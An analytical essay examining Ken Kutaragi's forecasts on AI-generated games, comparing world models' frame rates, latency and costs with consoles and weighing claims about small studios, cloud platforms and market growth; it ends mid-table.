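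The most obvious remedy is a longer context. This takes more computation, because the model has to process more frames at every step, and Zhou and colleagues found that it doesn't always improve the results. They ran LingBot-World 2.0 with its full history, with recent frames only, and with recent frames plus older ones that overlap the current view. Recent frames alone did worst on every measure of people, objects and scenery. Adding the overlapping older frames did about as well as using the full history on most of these measures and better on events, and took 263 seconds per video instead of 322.

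Several models now choose old frames by their camera position. Matrix-Game 3.5 also stores patches of earlier images with their locations in three-dimensional space, so that it can line them up with a new view. When Si and colleagues supplied a perfect recording of everything before the return, this model reproduced the three-dimensional layout best from new positions. When it had to generate the whole journey itself, its stored images could contain errors, and it scored close to the bottom.

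Drift needs a different fix. AlayaWorld trains its model on deliberately damaged frame histories and on errors from the model's own earlier runs, so that it learns to produce a good frame after a bad one. This keeps details such as the wallpaper sharp, but it can't restore an armchair that has disappeared.

The remaining remedy is to restore the game state. *PlayGen2* (2026) argues for storing this state separately from the generated images. It cites a test called WorldProbe, in which recent models still lost track of places and objects during long exploration. If software records that the study contains an armchair, the image model only has to draw it.

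### The main systems

The first systems to attract wide attention copied existing games. In 2024, Google's GameNGen used a diffusion model to generate *Doom* at 20 frames a second on a single AI chip, and Decart's Oasis generated a *Minecraft*-like game in real time. That December, Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2, which could turn a single image into a 3D world that people explored with a keyboard and mouse. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) notes that Genie 2 kept track of places out of view for only about ten seconds and was too slow for real-time play.

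Microsoft released WHAM under the name Muse in 2025 as a tool for trying out game ideas. The new WHAM-RT produces accurate play for at least five minutes, which is surprising for a model with a context of nine frames, or just under a second at the frame rate of its training data. This is probably because it only has to show one map, which it learned in training. If the player leaves a room in *Bleeding Edge* and returns, the model can redraw the room because it is part of the game. The model could not rely on its training in this way to redraw a room that somebody had just imagined.

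Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates worlds from a written description. It renders them in 720p at 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. People can change the weather or add a character by typing while they explore. The public version, Project Genie, first makes a still image that the user can correct, then turns it into a world, according to aggregoctt's *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*. At launch, Genie 3 allowed few kinds of action beyond moving about, and it couldn't reliably simulate several characters at once. Google may not be putting most of its effort into games. Two members of the Genie team told heise online, in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, that they think mainly of robotics and of simulating disasters.

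Google announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October, three weeks after Kutaragi's remarks appeared (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the scene as it unfolds. Gemini splits a complicated request into steps and revises those steps if the user interrupts with a new idea (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Google opened Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, and developers can build on it too. Its resolution is 720p, the same as Genie 3's (gen-ai.news, *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API*, 2026).

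Sources disagree on how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists "around a minute of continuous interaction" among the limitations, which is the safer figure because it is the developer's own account of what people can use. The page also warns that objects can change during a session. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects cases that viewers soon found in Google's own demonstrations. A castle tower turns from square to round, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet. A handful of clips can't show how often this happens, and Si and colleagues tested Genie 3 rather than Genie 4.

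LingBot-World 2.0, which the Chinese company Robbyant released in July with its code and model files, offers more to do. Players can fight, shoot arrows, cast spells and summon storms. One AI agent can control the character while another proposes new events, and several people can enter the same world. The world model generates smaller pictures at a lower frame rate, and a second program enlarges them and inserts extra frames to reach 720p at 60 frames a second. This requires several processors, but a smaller version runs on one. Characters sometimes pass through each other because the model learned from pixels and has no separate rules for collisions.

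| System | How it works | Picture and speed | How long it holds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHAM-RT | Predicts tokens; one game only | Trained on 300 × 180 video; 17 frames a second | At least 5 minutes |
| Genie 3 | Generates worlds from text or images | 720p; 24 frames a second | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | As Genie 3, with sound and a guiding Gemini model | 720p; real time | About 1 minute of interaction |
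| LingBot-World 2.0 | Diffusion, distilled to a few steps | 720p; 60 frames a second, some of them inserted | Over an hour without visible decay, but places change |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | An engine keeps the state; a diffusion model draws | 864 × 480; 60 frames a second | State lasts as long as the engine runs; picture tests lasted 40 seconds |

### Code for the rules

AI can also make a game without predicting any frames. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, can write the rules for a conventional game engine, lay out the scenes and request 3D models from another AI generator. When the user asks for a castle with a gorge, the agent produces a file that specifies the gorge's width. The engine then runs the game like any other. If a dragon gets stuck in the castle gate, the agent or a person can find and correct the faulty line, and the fix will apply in every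 later session.

Matrix-Game 4.0 combines a game engine with a video model. The engine runs a plain version of the game, in which buildings are coloured boxes and people are block figures. For each frame, it passes this rough picture to the video model, along with a caption listing the objects in view and what is happening to them. The video model turns the boxes into stone walls and the block figures into people. When a player shoots at an oil barrel, the engine calculates whether the shot hits, and the video model draws the explosion.

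The coding agent can change the game during development or play. Zhang and colleagues used it to give a shooting game a shield that breaks after enough damage, and to turn a driving game into a police chase. They also describe what should happen when a player opens a door with nothing behind it. The agent might invent a storage room with a locked iron chest and submit it to the engine, which would then track whether the chest is locked. The agent would be improvising the room, as a world model would, but the room would still be there when the player came back.

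The engine could also enforce the rule against wishing, since it would determine whether a player who tried to jump the gorge reached the other side.

Other groups are working on similar hybrids, mostly with longer delays. Zhang and colleagues give a delay of 0.11 seconds for their own system, Matrix-Game 4.0, compared with about 0.5 seconds for StreamRender-H3 on eight data-centre processors, 0.9 for AgentGarten, 1.6 for Magpie and about ten for a streaming version of Code World Model. The comparison somewhat favours Matrix-Game 4.0, because they measured its delay directly but estimated most of the others from published processing times, and three of the four rivals produce larger pictures.

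A more serious limitation is that each game needs its own video model. To train the one for the medieval castle, Zhang and colleagues recorded 290 hours of a detailed Unreal version of the castle alongside the same scenes in plain boxes, so someone had to build the detailed castle first. The agent can add rules and rearrange the scenery, but the video model has not been trained on other settings a player might request, such as an underwater city.

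AI-written code for a conventional engine is clearly the most reliable approach. Its bugs can be bad, but people can reproduce and fix them. A hybrid's rules are equally dependable, though the video model could still draw an open door where the engine has a closed one. A world model on its own doesn't guarantee dependable rules, and when a tower changes shape, developers have no single line of code to correct.

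Code is expensive to write and test, but the finished game needs no AI to run. A world model has to run a large network for every moment of play, and most of the systems here need data-centre hardware to do that. Matrix-Game 4.0 needs both the code and the network, but it runs on one home graphics card. With fixed captions, it reaches about 58 frames a second on a cheaper card, the RTX 5070 Ti.

World models give a daydreamer the most freedom, because the user can ask for something nobody prepared and see it almost at once. But they produce a picture of a shop rather than a working shop, with stock that runs out and a shopkeeper who remembers a debt. A coding agent can build a working shop, but the user has to wait, and the agent must be able to express the idea as a program. A world model is the better tool for a fantasy that lasts a minute, but if the user wants to return next week, something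 has to store the world, and so far that means code.

### Music

Kutaragi's forecast covers music as well as video, and AI can already generate music fast enough for real-time use. In June 2025, Google released Magenta RealTime, an openly available model that generates music faster than the music plays. It works much like a token-based world model. An encoder compresses the sound into tokens, and the model predicts the next two seconds from the previous ten and from a style the user describes in words or with a sample recording. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound while the model starts on the next two seconds.

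The model responds more slowly than a game does. If the user changes the style from calm to menacing, they hear the change two seconds or more later. That is fast enough for a gathering storm, but too slow for a chord that must coincide with a sword blow. Conventional games handle such moments by storing short music recordings and switching or layering them as the game state changes.

Genie 4 generates sound together with its pictures, including background noise and dialogue that adapts to the scene. Popular AI also lists music among the model's abilities, and one of Google's demonstrations shows a man playing the saxophone on a platform in a lake. Google DeepMind still lists the accuracy of real-time audio as a limitation.

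Music can change between visits, as a room can. Film and game composers often give a place or a character a theme and bring it back later. A model that works from the last ten seconds can't do that unless other software has stored the theme. Without that record, when the player returns to the castle after half an hour, the model can generate suitably grand music, but not the tune that played on the first visit.

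## Whether AI can match console speed by 2028 or 2029

Kutaragi predicts "the same speed as today's consoles", as Đorđe P quotes him, but gives no figures, so anyone checking the forecast has to supply them. Current consoles can send 4K images (3840 × 2160 pixels) to a television. At 60 frames a second, there are 16.7 milliseconds for each image. Latency is usually between 50 and 150 milliseconds, depending on the game and the television.

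Frame rate and latency measure speed directly. The test also includes resolution, a measure of picture quality, because a generator can reach almost any frame rate if the picture is small enough. To replace games, a generator would also have to keep its world consistent for hours, let several people play at once, and be cheap enough to leave running all evening. Kutaragi's date doesn't cover these requirements, so he could be right about 2029 even if AI still can't replace a console.

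### Counting pixels

Multiplying resolution by frame rate gives the number of pixels a system produces each second. Genie 3, from August 2025, produces 1280 × 720 pixels at 24 frames a second, or about 22 million pixels a second. A 4K picture at 60 frames a second takes 498 million, which is 22.5 times as many, or about 4.5 doublings. From August 2025, speed would have to double every nine months to reach the 4K rate by the end of 2028, or every twelve months by the end of 2029.

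More than a year of that time has passed. *Streaming-AAA* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Tencent that imitates the game *Genshin Impact* in 1080p (1920 × 1080 pixels) at 43 frames a second. This is four times Genie 3's pixel rate, but it would have to rise another 5.6 times to match console speed. The gap may be slightly wider, since the researchers trained the part that draws the final picture at 1792 × 1024.

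The fourfold increase in 15 months, which would be comfortably ahead of schedule, comes from a misleading comparison. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) lists another Tencent model, Yan, at 1080p and 60 frames a second. Tencent published Yan in August 2025, the same month as Genie 3 and 15 months before Streaming-AAA, yet Yan generates more pixels per second than Streaming-AAA.

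Models that generate any world on request are further behind, and their pixel rate has hardly risen. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a September release that produces 720p video at 24 frames a second, matching Genie 3 from 13 months earlier. Runway added sound and finer control, so a user can type an instruction to any character or flood a room. Google also kept Genie 4 at 720p.

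The table shows how fast each system would have to improve from December 2026 to reach 4K at 60 frames a second.

| System | What it generates | Million pixels a second | Times short of 4K at 60 | Doubling time needed for end of 2028 | For end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWM Worlds 2 | Any world, on request | 22 | 22.5 | 5.6 months | 8.2 months |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | The look of one game, on a home graphics card | 25 | 20 | 5.8 months | 8.6 months |
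| Streaming-AAA | One game, in a data centre | 89 | 5.6 | 10 months | 15 months |
| Yan | Game worlds | 124 | 4 | 12.5 months | 18.5 months |

The target is stricter than it needs to be, because many console games draw 2560 × 1440 pixels or fewer per frame and rely on upscaling, in which software enlarges the picture and fills in the missing detail. At 60 frames a second, that resolution requires 221 million pixels a second, and Yan is within a factor of two of that rate. AI video can also use upscaling, as LingBot-World 2.0 already does. If 1080p with upscaling counts, Streaming-AAA needs to be only 1.4 times as fast as it is now. GWM Worlds 2 needs to be 5.6 times as fast, which means doubling its speed every 15 months until the end of 2029.

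Software can also insert extra frames between the generated ones. *Fewer, Better Frames* (2026) applies AMD's frame-generation software, FSR4, to a world model as a proof of concept. The extra frames make motion smoother, but they don't respond to new input from the player. If the software blends two finished frames, it also has to hold one back until the next is ready. A fair test should therefore count only the frames that the model itself generates.

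Published speeds are also less reliable than they look. The survey lists Matrix-Game 3.0, a predecessor of Matrix-Game 4.0, at 40 frames a second at 720p, and *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) includes it among the models that run in real time on one graphics processor. When Hu and colleagues ran it for comparison, they got 6.1 frames a second and a delay of almost ten seconds. Differences in chips and settings probably explain most of the gap, but a trend line based on such figures could easily be off by a year or two.

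### Why four times the pixels can cost more than four times the work

At 4K, Matrix-Game 4.0 would need about 8,100 patches for each group of four frames instead of 405, and at 60 frames a second it would have to produce over 120,000 patches every second. The model uses attention, which compares each patch with the others in its group and with those kept from earlier. With 20 times as many patches in both sets, it would make 400 times as many comparisons for each group. Better compression could reduce this, and attention is only part of the model's computation, but a home system of this design couldn't reach 4K simply by scaling up.

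Streaming-AAA reaches 1080p by avoiding most of these comparisons. Within a picture, it mainly uses convolutions, which combine each point only with its neighbours. It uses attention mostly to compare a point with the same point in earlier frames, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The network is also small by current standards, with 1.2 billion adjustable values. Hu and colleagues built it from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022.

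The model can be small because it has little to learn. It learned from about 22,000 one-minute videos, which AI-controlled characters recorded on a bank of PCs across about five square kilometres of *Genshin Impact*. The player can walk, turn, jump and meet the game's monsters, but can't attack. Hu and colleagues call the result "production-grade" gameplay, which is a generous description of a game without fighting. They admit that the model doesn't transfer well to other games.

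### Delay in a data centre and at home

Like Matrix-Game 4.0, Streaming-AAA generates frames in groups of four. Each group takes 93 milliseconds, which works out to 43 frames a second. To reach 60 frames a second, it would have to finish each group in 67 milliseconds.

A second processor then spends 58 milliseconds turning the group into visible pictures while the first starts on the next group. A button press usually arrives when a group is already under way, so Hu and colleagues add half a group of waiting time:

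93 × 1.5 + 58 ≈ 198 milliseconds

They calculated this figure from the separate stages rather than timing a player's button press. It also leaves out video compression and the network. Light takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back through fibre-optic cable, but routers, video compression and home Wi-Fi commonly add a few tens of milliseconds more. Allowing 40 milliseconds for all of this would bring the total to nearly 240, or about 14 frames at 60 frames a second. That delay might not bother someone walking through an imagined city, but in a fighting game a punch would land before the player's response to it appeared on screen.

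Even if the model could generate 60 frames a second, the same formula would give a delay of 158 milliseconds, not counting the network. Shorter groups would reduce the delay more than a higher frame rate would.

Generating the game at home avoids network delay, and Matrix-Game 4.0's delay of 112 milliseconds is within the range of ordinary console games. In the optimisation record that Zhang and colleagues published, a late set of software improvements raised the speed only from 58 to 66 frames a second but cut the delay from 367 milliseconds to 121. The game engine feeding the model runs at 60 frames a second, so before the improvements the model probably kept falling slightly behind, and frames piled up in a queue. A generator that almost matches a console's frame rate may therefore feel far worse than a console.

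Whether AI can meet Kutaragi's date depends heavily on whether it runs in a data centre or on a home device, because the data-centre systems produce more pixels than the home system but have a longer delay.

### What an hour of play costs

Hu and colleagues used two Nvidia A800s for each player. The A800 is a version of the A100 chip made for the Chinese market. Its server version can draw up to 400 watts, so the two chips alone use up to about 0.8 kilowatt-hours in an hour of play. Cloud companies commonly rented out A100s for one to two dollars an hour each in 2025. At that price, two chips would cost two to four dollars an hour, or about $1,000 to $2,000 a year for someone who plays ten hours a week.

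A home console costs much less per hour. A $600 machine used ten hours a week for five years costs 23 cents an hour, and electricity adds another three or four cents at about 200 watts.

| | Approximate power | Approximate cost per hour | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console at home | 200 watts, whole machine | 26 cents | Up to 4K, often upscaled |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 at home | Up to 575 watts, graphics card only | 87 cents | 864 × 480 |
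| Streaming-AAA in a data centre | Up to 800 watts, chips only | $2 to $4 | 1080p |

The estimate for Matrix-Game 4.0 includes the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, spread over the same five years, but not the rest of the PC. All of these figures use an electricity price of 17 cents a kilowatt-hour and exclude the price of games. They are rough, but even large errors would not change the ranking. Per pixel, the home AI system uses about 25 times as much energy as a console rendering at 1440p and 60 frames a second.

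World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), a demonstration that lets people move a camera through generated scenes, streams up to 15 frames a second from cloud processors. The company acknowledges that this is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods" but expects the cost to fall as hardware and software improve.

Adding a second player makes the problem harder. In a conventional online game, the server mostly sends positions and events, and each player's own console draws the view. In a generated world, somebody has to pay for a separate stream of AI pictures for every player, and the streams have to be consistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues say their engine could let several players share its record of the world, but they list consistent views between players as future work.

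### Reasons to take the date seriously

Data-centre chips may already be fast enough to run a single game at console speed. The A800 uses a chip design from 2020. Nvidia rates its B200, announced in 2024, at about seven times the arithmetic speed and four times the memory bandwidth. Streaming-AAA needs 5.6 times its present speed to reach 4K at 60 frames a second. Programs seldom get the full rated speedup, and the model would need retraining for larger pictures, but this is familiar engineering work. With upscaling from 1080p, a newer chip would probably be enough on its own.

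Software has improved even faster than chips, and most of Matrix-Game 4.0's 19-fold gain came from more efficient code rather than distillation. Coding agents suit this work well because a test can immediately show whether new code produces the same output faster. If AI does more of this work, the gains could come sooner than past experience suggests.

There is also commercial pressure to match console speed. On 28 September, the day before Kutaragi spoke at CEREC, World Labs announced that it was joining AMD. AMD supplies the main processors of the current PlayStation and Xbox, and it now has a team that builds real-time world models. A year earlier, World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) had shown a generated scene running at interactive speed on one data-centre chip.

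### Reasons to doubt it

Some past gains can't be repeated, because distillation has already cut some models to a single noise-removal step, the minimum. Chips improve more slowly than the table requires for a home device or for general worlds. Computing power per dollar has tended to double about every two years, which would provide between one and two of the 4.3 doublings that Matrix-Game 4.0 needs by the end of 2029. Software would have to provide the rest. A target of 1080p with upscaling is more realistic, since it requires a fivefold gain in total.

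Home users also have to be able to buy the hardware. Kutaragi mentioned the sharp rise in component costs in his later interview with The Game Business. *Twórca PlayStation przewiduje koniec konsol* ("PlayStation's creator predicts the end of consoles"; Berlik, 2026) singles out expensive graphics cards and memory shortages. Matrix-Game 4.0 uses up to 18 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 5090 and up to 11 on the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti. A faster chip in 2028 won't help many players if it costs more than today's.

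Long-run consistency is the larger obstacle, and improving it takes computing power that could otherwise go to speed. Streaming-AAA keeps a record of 30 moments from about the last 16 seconds, eight of them recent and 22 spaced further apart. When Hu and colleagues turned the camera away for eight seconds and back, the scene was essentially unchanged. They also played for an hour without the picture decaying. But anything that happened 20 seconds ago is outside the record. They kept the record short because storing every frame over a long period would increase the delay and lower the frame rate.

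A developer who makes a model twice as fast can either double the pixels or use the extra speed to let the model remember more and allow more kinds of action. Runway's and Google's recent releases suggest that developers of general models prefer other improvements to more pixels. That may be the right choice for users, but it makes 4K at 60 frames a second less likely by Kutaragi's date.

Session lengths are far behind frame rates. Even if Genie 4 allows two-minute sessions, as gen-ai.news reported in *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), Google would have to double that limit every six months to reach two hours by the end of 2029. If the limit is due to cost, Google could lift it at any time, and Runway sets no fixed length, but a longer session doesn't guarantee that the world will stay consistent. Stevenson and colleagues wrote in November that many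 world models still struggle to produce long, consistent, high-quality play in real time, and that those fast enough often allow only simple interactions.

### Where the date might come from

Kutaragi did not name a source for his date. The closest well-known forecast is from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who told reporters in March 2024 that games with every pixel generated in real time were perhaps five to ten years away, or 2029 to 2034. Kutaragi mentioned Nvidia in the 4Gamer interview, and the later of his two years, 2029, matches the early end of Huang's range. This is weak evidence that Huang was his source, and if he was, Kutaragi kept only the optimistic end of the forecast.

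He may equally have worked it out himself, since he gave 高村 a similar date as his own view. His example there, the AI-made serial dramas, also suggests a standard of quality, because people watch them as finished entertainment. Real-time AI video had already existed for more than a year when he spoke, and Runway had released a version with sound that same month, but none of it was good enough for an audience watching for the story rather than the technology.

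Huang sells the chips that such games would need, and Kutaragi runs AI companies. Neither has published a calculation that others could check.

### What would count as a hit or a miss

A reasonable test of the speed claim is whether, by the end of 2029, the public can buy a product that generates any world the user describes, with sound, at 1080p or better. The model itself should produce 60 frames a second, and the picture should respond to input within 150 milliseconds, including any network delay. Upscaling to 4K would be acceptable, since consoles do it. An outside tester should take the measurements because published speeds vary widely. A system that produced 30 frames a second would earn a weaker pass, since many console games run at that rate.

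By this test, the forecast has a fair chance of coming true by 2029 and a poor chance by 2028. General models need to become 5.6 times as fast, which newer chips and better code could plausibly achieve in three years if developers use the gains for speed. If they are on course, they should reach 1080p at 24 to 30 frames a second by about the middle of 2028. If Google and Runway still offer 720p at 24 frames a second by then, the forecast is unlikely to come true. It will have failed if only models of single games reach console speed by the end of 2029, because a player limited to the world of *Genshin Impact* can't turn daydreams into content.

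A test for replacing a console would be tougher. Two friends would describe a castle, play in it for two hours and return the following weekend to find the same rooms, the same locked chest and the gate still damaged from their last visit. Each would pay less than a dollar an hour. An engine that stores the castle could keep the rooms and chest the same today, but no documented system can yet do this for any world the friends might ask for.

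## Smaller studios, no consoles and a hundredfold market

In autumn 2026, Kutaragi also said that studios will shrink to ten or twenty people, that consoles may become unnecessary, and that the market could grow a hundredfold. The studio forecast has the most evidence, and the market forecast has almost none.

### Ten or twenty people

Kutaragi's case for small teams is mostly about management. He told 高村 that a big project commits a huge number of people, a huge budget and years of work to one shared agenda. More staff means more managers, and the team ends up following a plot it settled long ago. Ten people can agree on a change and make it, but hundreds or thousands can't, so he wants an AI partner that can do a hundred people's work. He said a growing number of people outside Japan already work this way, and that studios won't need to spend years on each AAA sequel.

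Kutaragi presumably means that ten people could make a game that looks and plays like today's AAA games, since an actual AAA game is by definition made by a large team. But a studio with 300 people could use the same AI, and players would then compare the ten-person game with the larger studio's game.

Suppose an AAA game takes 300 people five years, or 1,500 person-years. For twenty people to make it in the same time, AI would have to make each of them 15 times as productive as a developer is now. That is well below the hundredfold gain Kutaragi mentions, but AI would have to speed up nearly all of the work. If it made 90% of the work a hundred times faster and didn't help with the rest, the game would still take about 164 person-years, or about eight years for twenty people.

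A small core team can already make a lavish game. The French studio Sandfall Interactive made the 2025 role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* with a core team of about 30. It also hired outside animators, musicians and testers, so many more people worked on the game. The studio relied on a ready-made engine, which suggests that studios can shrink for reasons other than generative AI.

Kutaragi's example is the AI-made serial dramas from Zhejiang, which their producers revise to suit viewers. He presents them as the latest step after cinema films, Hollywood's seasonal series and Netflix's release of whole seasons at once. Short dramas earned about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) in China in 2024, more than the country's cinemas, though most of them still had human actors.

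But a drama is much easier to revise than a game. An episode lasts a minute or two, and the producers can abandon a storyline without damaging the others. If a game's developers let the hero jump a little further, they may have to check every gap in every level. Companies that run online games have also been adjusting them for years in response to players' behaviour. AI would help them make the next version faster, but they would still have to find out whether it works.

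### What studios have saved so far

*Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026), a Wharton School study, provides the best evidence on savings. It is based on 20 interviews at American and European studios, all of which already used AI to some extent. An executive at a young independent studio estimated that four weeks of work on a vertical slice, a short but polished sample of a game, would produce what used to take four months. A developer on the Roblox platform made 30 icons in a day instead of waiting weeks for a contractor. Another studio cut the time to write and test a change from weeks to a day.

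These are the interviewees' own estimates, and a vertical slice is a small part of a finished game. A fourfold gain is also far smaller than a fifteenfold one. The gain for icons was larger, but much of it probably came from not waiting for someone else.

Ahmed's study supports Kutaragi's point about management. It found the largest gains where one person could finish a job that used to pass between departments. A finance team that had waited two or three days for figures from colleagues in another time zone now gets them by pressing a button. One studio designed around AI from the start had only five technical staff, and a company making a game engine and platform had about 22 people. But only three of the 20 studios had AI workflows that covered a whole team, and all three were new. At one AAA studio, employees had to justify needing a chatbot. So the companies that make the games Kutaragi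 is talking about were among the slower to change, and the study has no example of a small team finishing an AAA game.

Capcom, which makes *Resident Evil*, uses AI for work that its staff find repetitive. Video Games Chronicle's *Capcom* (2026) describes software agents that test a game overnight. One agent reports possible faults, and another checks them against the director's concept and screens out whatever doesn't fit, so people have far less to check in the morning. Capcom's technical director, Kazuki Abe, said humans control the instructions and the results, while AI handles the steps between. Capcom gave no figure for the time saved. Its head of AI, Shinichi Inoue, wants to get back to the days when everyone on a project understood its intentions. His aim is very close to Kutaragi's complaint about large teams, but he doesn't propose cutting the team to ten.

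According to Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI* (2025), Square Enix, the publisher of *Final Fantasy*, hopes that AI will handle 70% of its testing and debugging by the end of 2027, and is working on this with a University of Tokyo laboratory. DeepL (2026), which sells AI translation software, announced that Square Enix had adopted it in March 2026 across the company, which has more than 4,600 employees. Neither the target nor the purchase shows how much labour AI has saved.

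Two Square Enix talks at CEDEC, Japan's main conference for game developers, in July 2026 give a better idea of what AI can do there. *自社3Dアセットで学習した3D生成AIを研究開発する…スクウェア・エニックスの取り組みとは？* ("How Square Enix is developing a 3D-generating AI trained on its own assets"; 気賀沢, 2026) describes ATOGiS, a system that turns a picture into a 3D object and then tidies the polygon mesh that forms its surface. To avoid copyright problems, the company trained it on about 60,000 of its own models, mainly weapons and scenery. It left out surface textures and any model with 10,000 polygons or more, because complex objects and characters, which an AAA game needs in large numbers, take too long to learn and are hard to reproduce.

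For the other talk, a Square Enix designer built a prototype in which a knight fights his way forward with a sword. He had never used the game engine and left all the code to AI. 気賀沢's *生成AIで、ゼロからゲームのプロトタイピングを制作する* ("Making a game prototype from scratch with generative AI", 2026) reports that the AI added features nobody had asked for, produced results that didn't match the instructions and kept returning to the same points in conversation. He got further by numbering the tasks and keeping a file of rules for the AI to read. In a separate test, an AI tool turned a drawing of a man into a 3D model of about 700,000 polygons, but got the face, gun and pocket watch wrong, so he generated them separately.

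It is impressive that a designer with no engineering background could build a playable prototype, and the prototype would help a small team try out ideas. But it is still a demonstration to show colleagues. Most of the 1,500 person-years go into turning a demonstration into a product that runs for 40 hours without breaking.

### What a small team would still have to do

Ahmed found that AI was a poor substitute when the process mattered more than the document it produced. A studio can generate a plan in seconds, but its staff may not support a plan they haven't argued over. A team of ten would have less of this work to do because it has fewer people to persuade, which supports Kutaragi's argument.

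Finding customers would get harder. Shuhei Yamaguchi of the company 89PRODUCE made this argument about mobile games in a talk reported in *誰もがAIでゲームを作れる時代、勝負は「届け方」へ* ("When anyone can make games with AI, the contest is over how to reach players"; 各務, 2026). It applies equally to PC games. Steam, the largest PC games shop, added roughly 19,000 titles in 2024, and many of them attracted hardly any players. If AI lets ten people make what 300 make now, thousands of other groups of ten can do the same.

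Smaller studios could also copy each other. 渡邉 (2026), in *ゲーム制作にかかる時間は30分で模倣作も次々登場､生成AIが変える開発現場と｢アイデアを先に出したら負ける｣時代*, describes games that took as little as 30 minutes to make and were quickly imitated. The end of the title translates roughly as "an age when whoever reveals an idea first loses". A game made in half an hour is very different from an AAA game, but a studio whose advantage is cheap production can easily lose it when rivals can produce games just as cheaply.

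Even developers who are wary of AI share some of Kutaragi's concern about the size of projects. Masahiro Sakurai, who created *Kirby* and *Super Smash Bros.*, said in November that making games has become far too demanding, according to Famitsu's *桜井政博氏、生成AIへの考えかたを示す* ("Masahiro Sakurai gives his views on generative AI", 2026). He also said that he doesn't use generative AI for now and that it mustn't exploit anyone.

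Kutaragi's forecast about teams assumes that ten people will make a game that a large audience wants. If users generate their own daydreams, it isn't obvious what the ten people would do. He might mean that small teams come first and daydreams later, although he gave nearly the same date for both. The two forecasts fit together better if a small team creates the characters and the setting, and users then imagine their own stories there. That would also fit his remark to 高村 in the interview that Japan's strength is creating intellectual property, meaning characters and fictional worlds that a company can own and reuse. Those are worth money only if people want to daydream about somebody else's creations. On that reading, designed games survive, but AI changes who makes them and how much players can alter them.

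### Platforms that dissolve into the network

Kutaragi told GameBusiness.jp that platforms would "dissolve completely into the net", in the words of the summary on the republished version by 高村. By late November he was talking about the consoles themselves, and GamesRadar+ quotes him as saying that current machines are "super expensive", chiefly because of graphics boards. He said that making consoles more like PCs had worked for Sony and Microsoft, but that a PC now costs as much as a car. He thinks AI may lead to "some lightweight platform" instead, and said, "It will not be a console, it will not be a smartphone." He called the end of consoles a danger, and joked that his remarks were not an official comment from Sony.

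He is right that prices are rising. Consoles used to get cheaper as they aged, but the PlayStation 5 with a disc drive launched at $500 in 2020, and Sony raised its American price to $550 in August 2025. Microsoft had raised the Xbox Series X from its launch price of $500 to $650 by that October. Memory prices rose much faster. A 32-gigabyte set for a PC went from about $100 in mid-2025 to over $300 by the end of the year, because manufacturers had shifted production to chips for AI data centres. In November 2026, GamesRadar+ was still citing memory shortages as a reason for high prices. The comparison with a car is fair only between the most powerful PCs and used cars.

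Better chips are unlikely to solve this soon. 葛西 (2026), in *今この時代に「次世代ゲーム機」は可能なのか？* ("Is a next-generation console possible today?"), covers a CEDEC talk that named slowing progress in semiconductors as one of several obstacles to a new console generation. Moving the game to a data centre doesn't make the hardware cheap, because data centres use semiconductors too, and AI companies' demand for memory is one of the reasons consoles cost so much.

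One real advantage of a data centre is that people can share its machines. A console used for ten hours a week stands idle 94% of the time. If a quarter of subscribers play at the busiest hour, one shared machine can serve four subscribers. This is the economic case for cloud gaming, in which an ordinary game runs on a remote computer and streams to the player as video. Cloud gaming could support the lightweight device Kutaragi describes, since the player needs only a screen, a controller and a good connection.

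People have kept buying consoles and PCs through fifteen years of cloud gaming. OnLive launched its streaming service in 2010 and closed in 2015. Google opened Stadia in November 2019, shut it down in January 2023 and refunded customers for the games they had bought. Microsoft, Sony and Nvidia still run streaming services, so the technology works, but most players have used streaming in addition to a console or PC. Nintendo sold more than 10 million Switch 2 consoles, at $450 each, in under four months after the launch in June 2025.

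AI-generated games cost more to stream than ordinary ones. Nvidia's top cloud gaming plan costs about $20 a month for up to 100 hours, or 20 cents an hour if fully used. Streaming-AAA, the Tencent model that imitates *Genshin Impact*, needs chips that rent for $2 to $4 an hour, so its costs would have to fall by at least 90% to match. That might happen within several years, but until then, high console prices give players a reason to keep their current machine or stream ordinary games rather than switch to generated ones.

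### From 30 trillion yen to 3,000 trillion

Kutaragi's first figure, which Đorđe P quotes as "over 30 trillion yen", is sound. The research company Newzoo estimated in mid-2025 that players would spend about $189 billion on games that year, excluding consoles, and later raised the estimate to $197 billion. At 160 yen to the dollar, that is between 30 and 32 trillion yen.

At the same exchange rate, 3,000 trillion yen is about $19 trillion. If the yen strengthened to 150 to the dollar, it would be $20 trillion. Either figure is close to China's annual output and about 15% of world output, which is a little over $120 trillion. Games now account for about 0.15% of world output.

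Kutaragi's total of $19 trillion is about $2,300 a year for every person alive. Google AI Ultra, which gave access to Project Genie, cost $125 a month, or $1,500 a year, in the United States in February 2026, according to Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026). If everyone in the world subscribed at that price, the market would still be smaller than Kutaragi's total.

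He gave no date for the 3,000 trillion yen. To grow a hundredfold in *n* years, a market has to multiply by the *n*th root of 100 each year. The table also shows what share of world output $19 trillion would be by then, assuming world output grows 5% a year in dollars, including inflation.

| Time to grow a hundredfold | Growth needed each year | Share of world output at the end |
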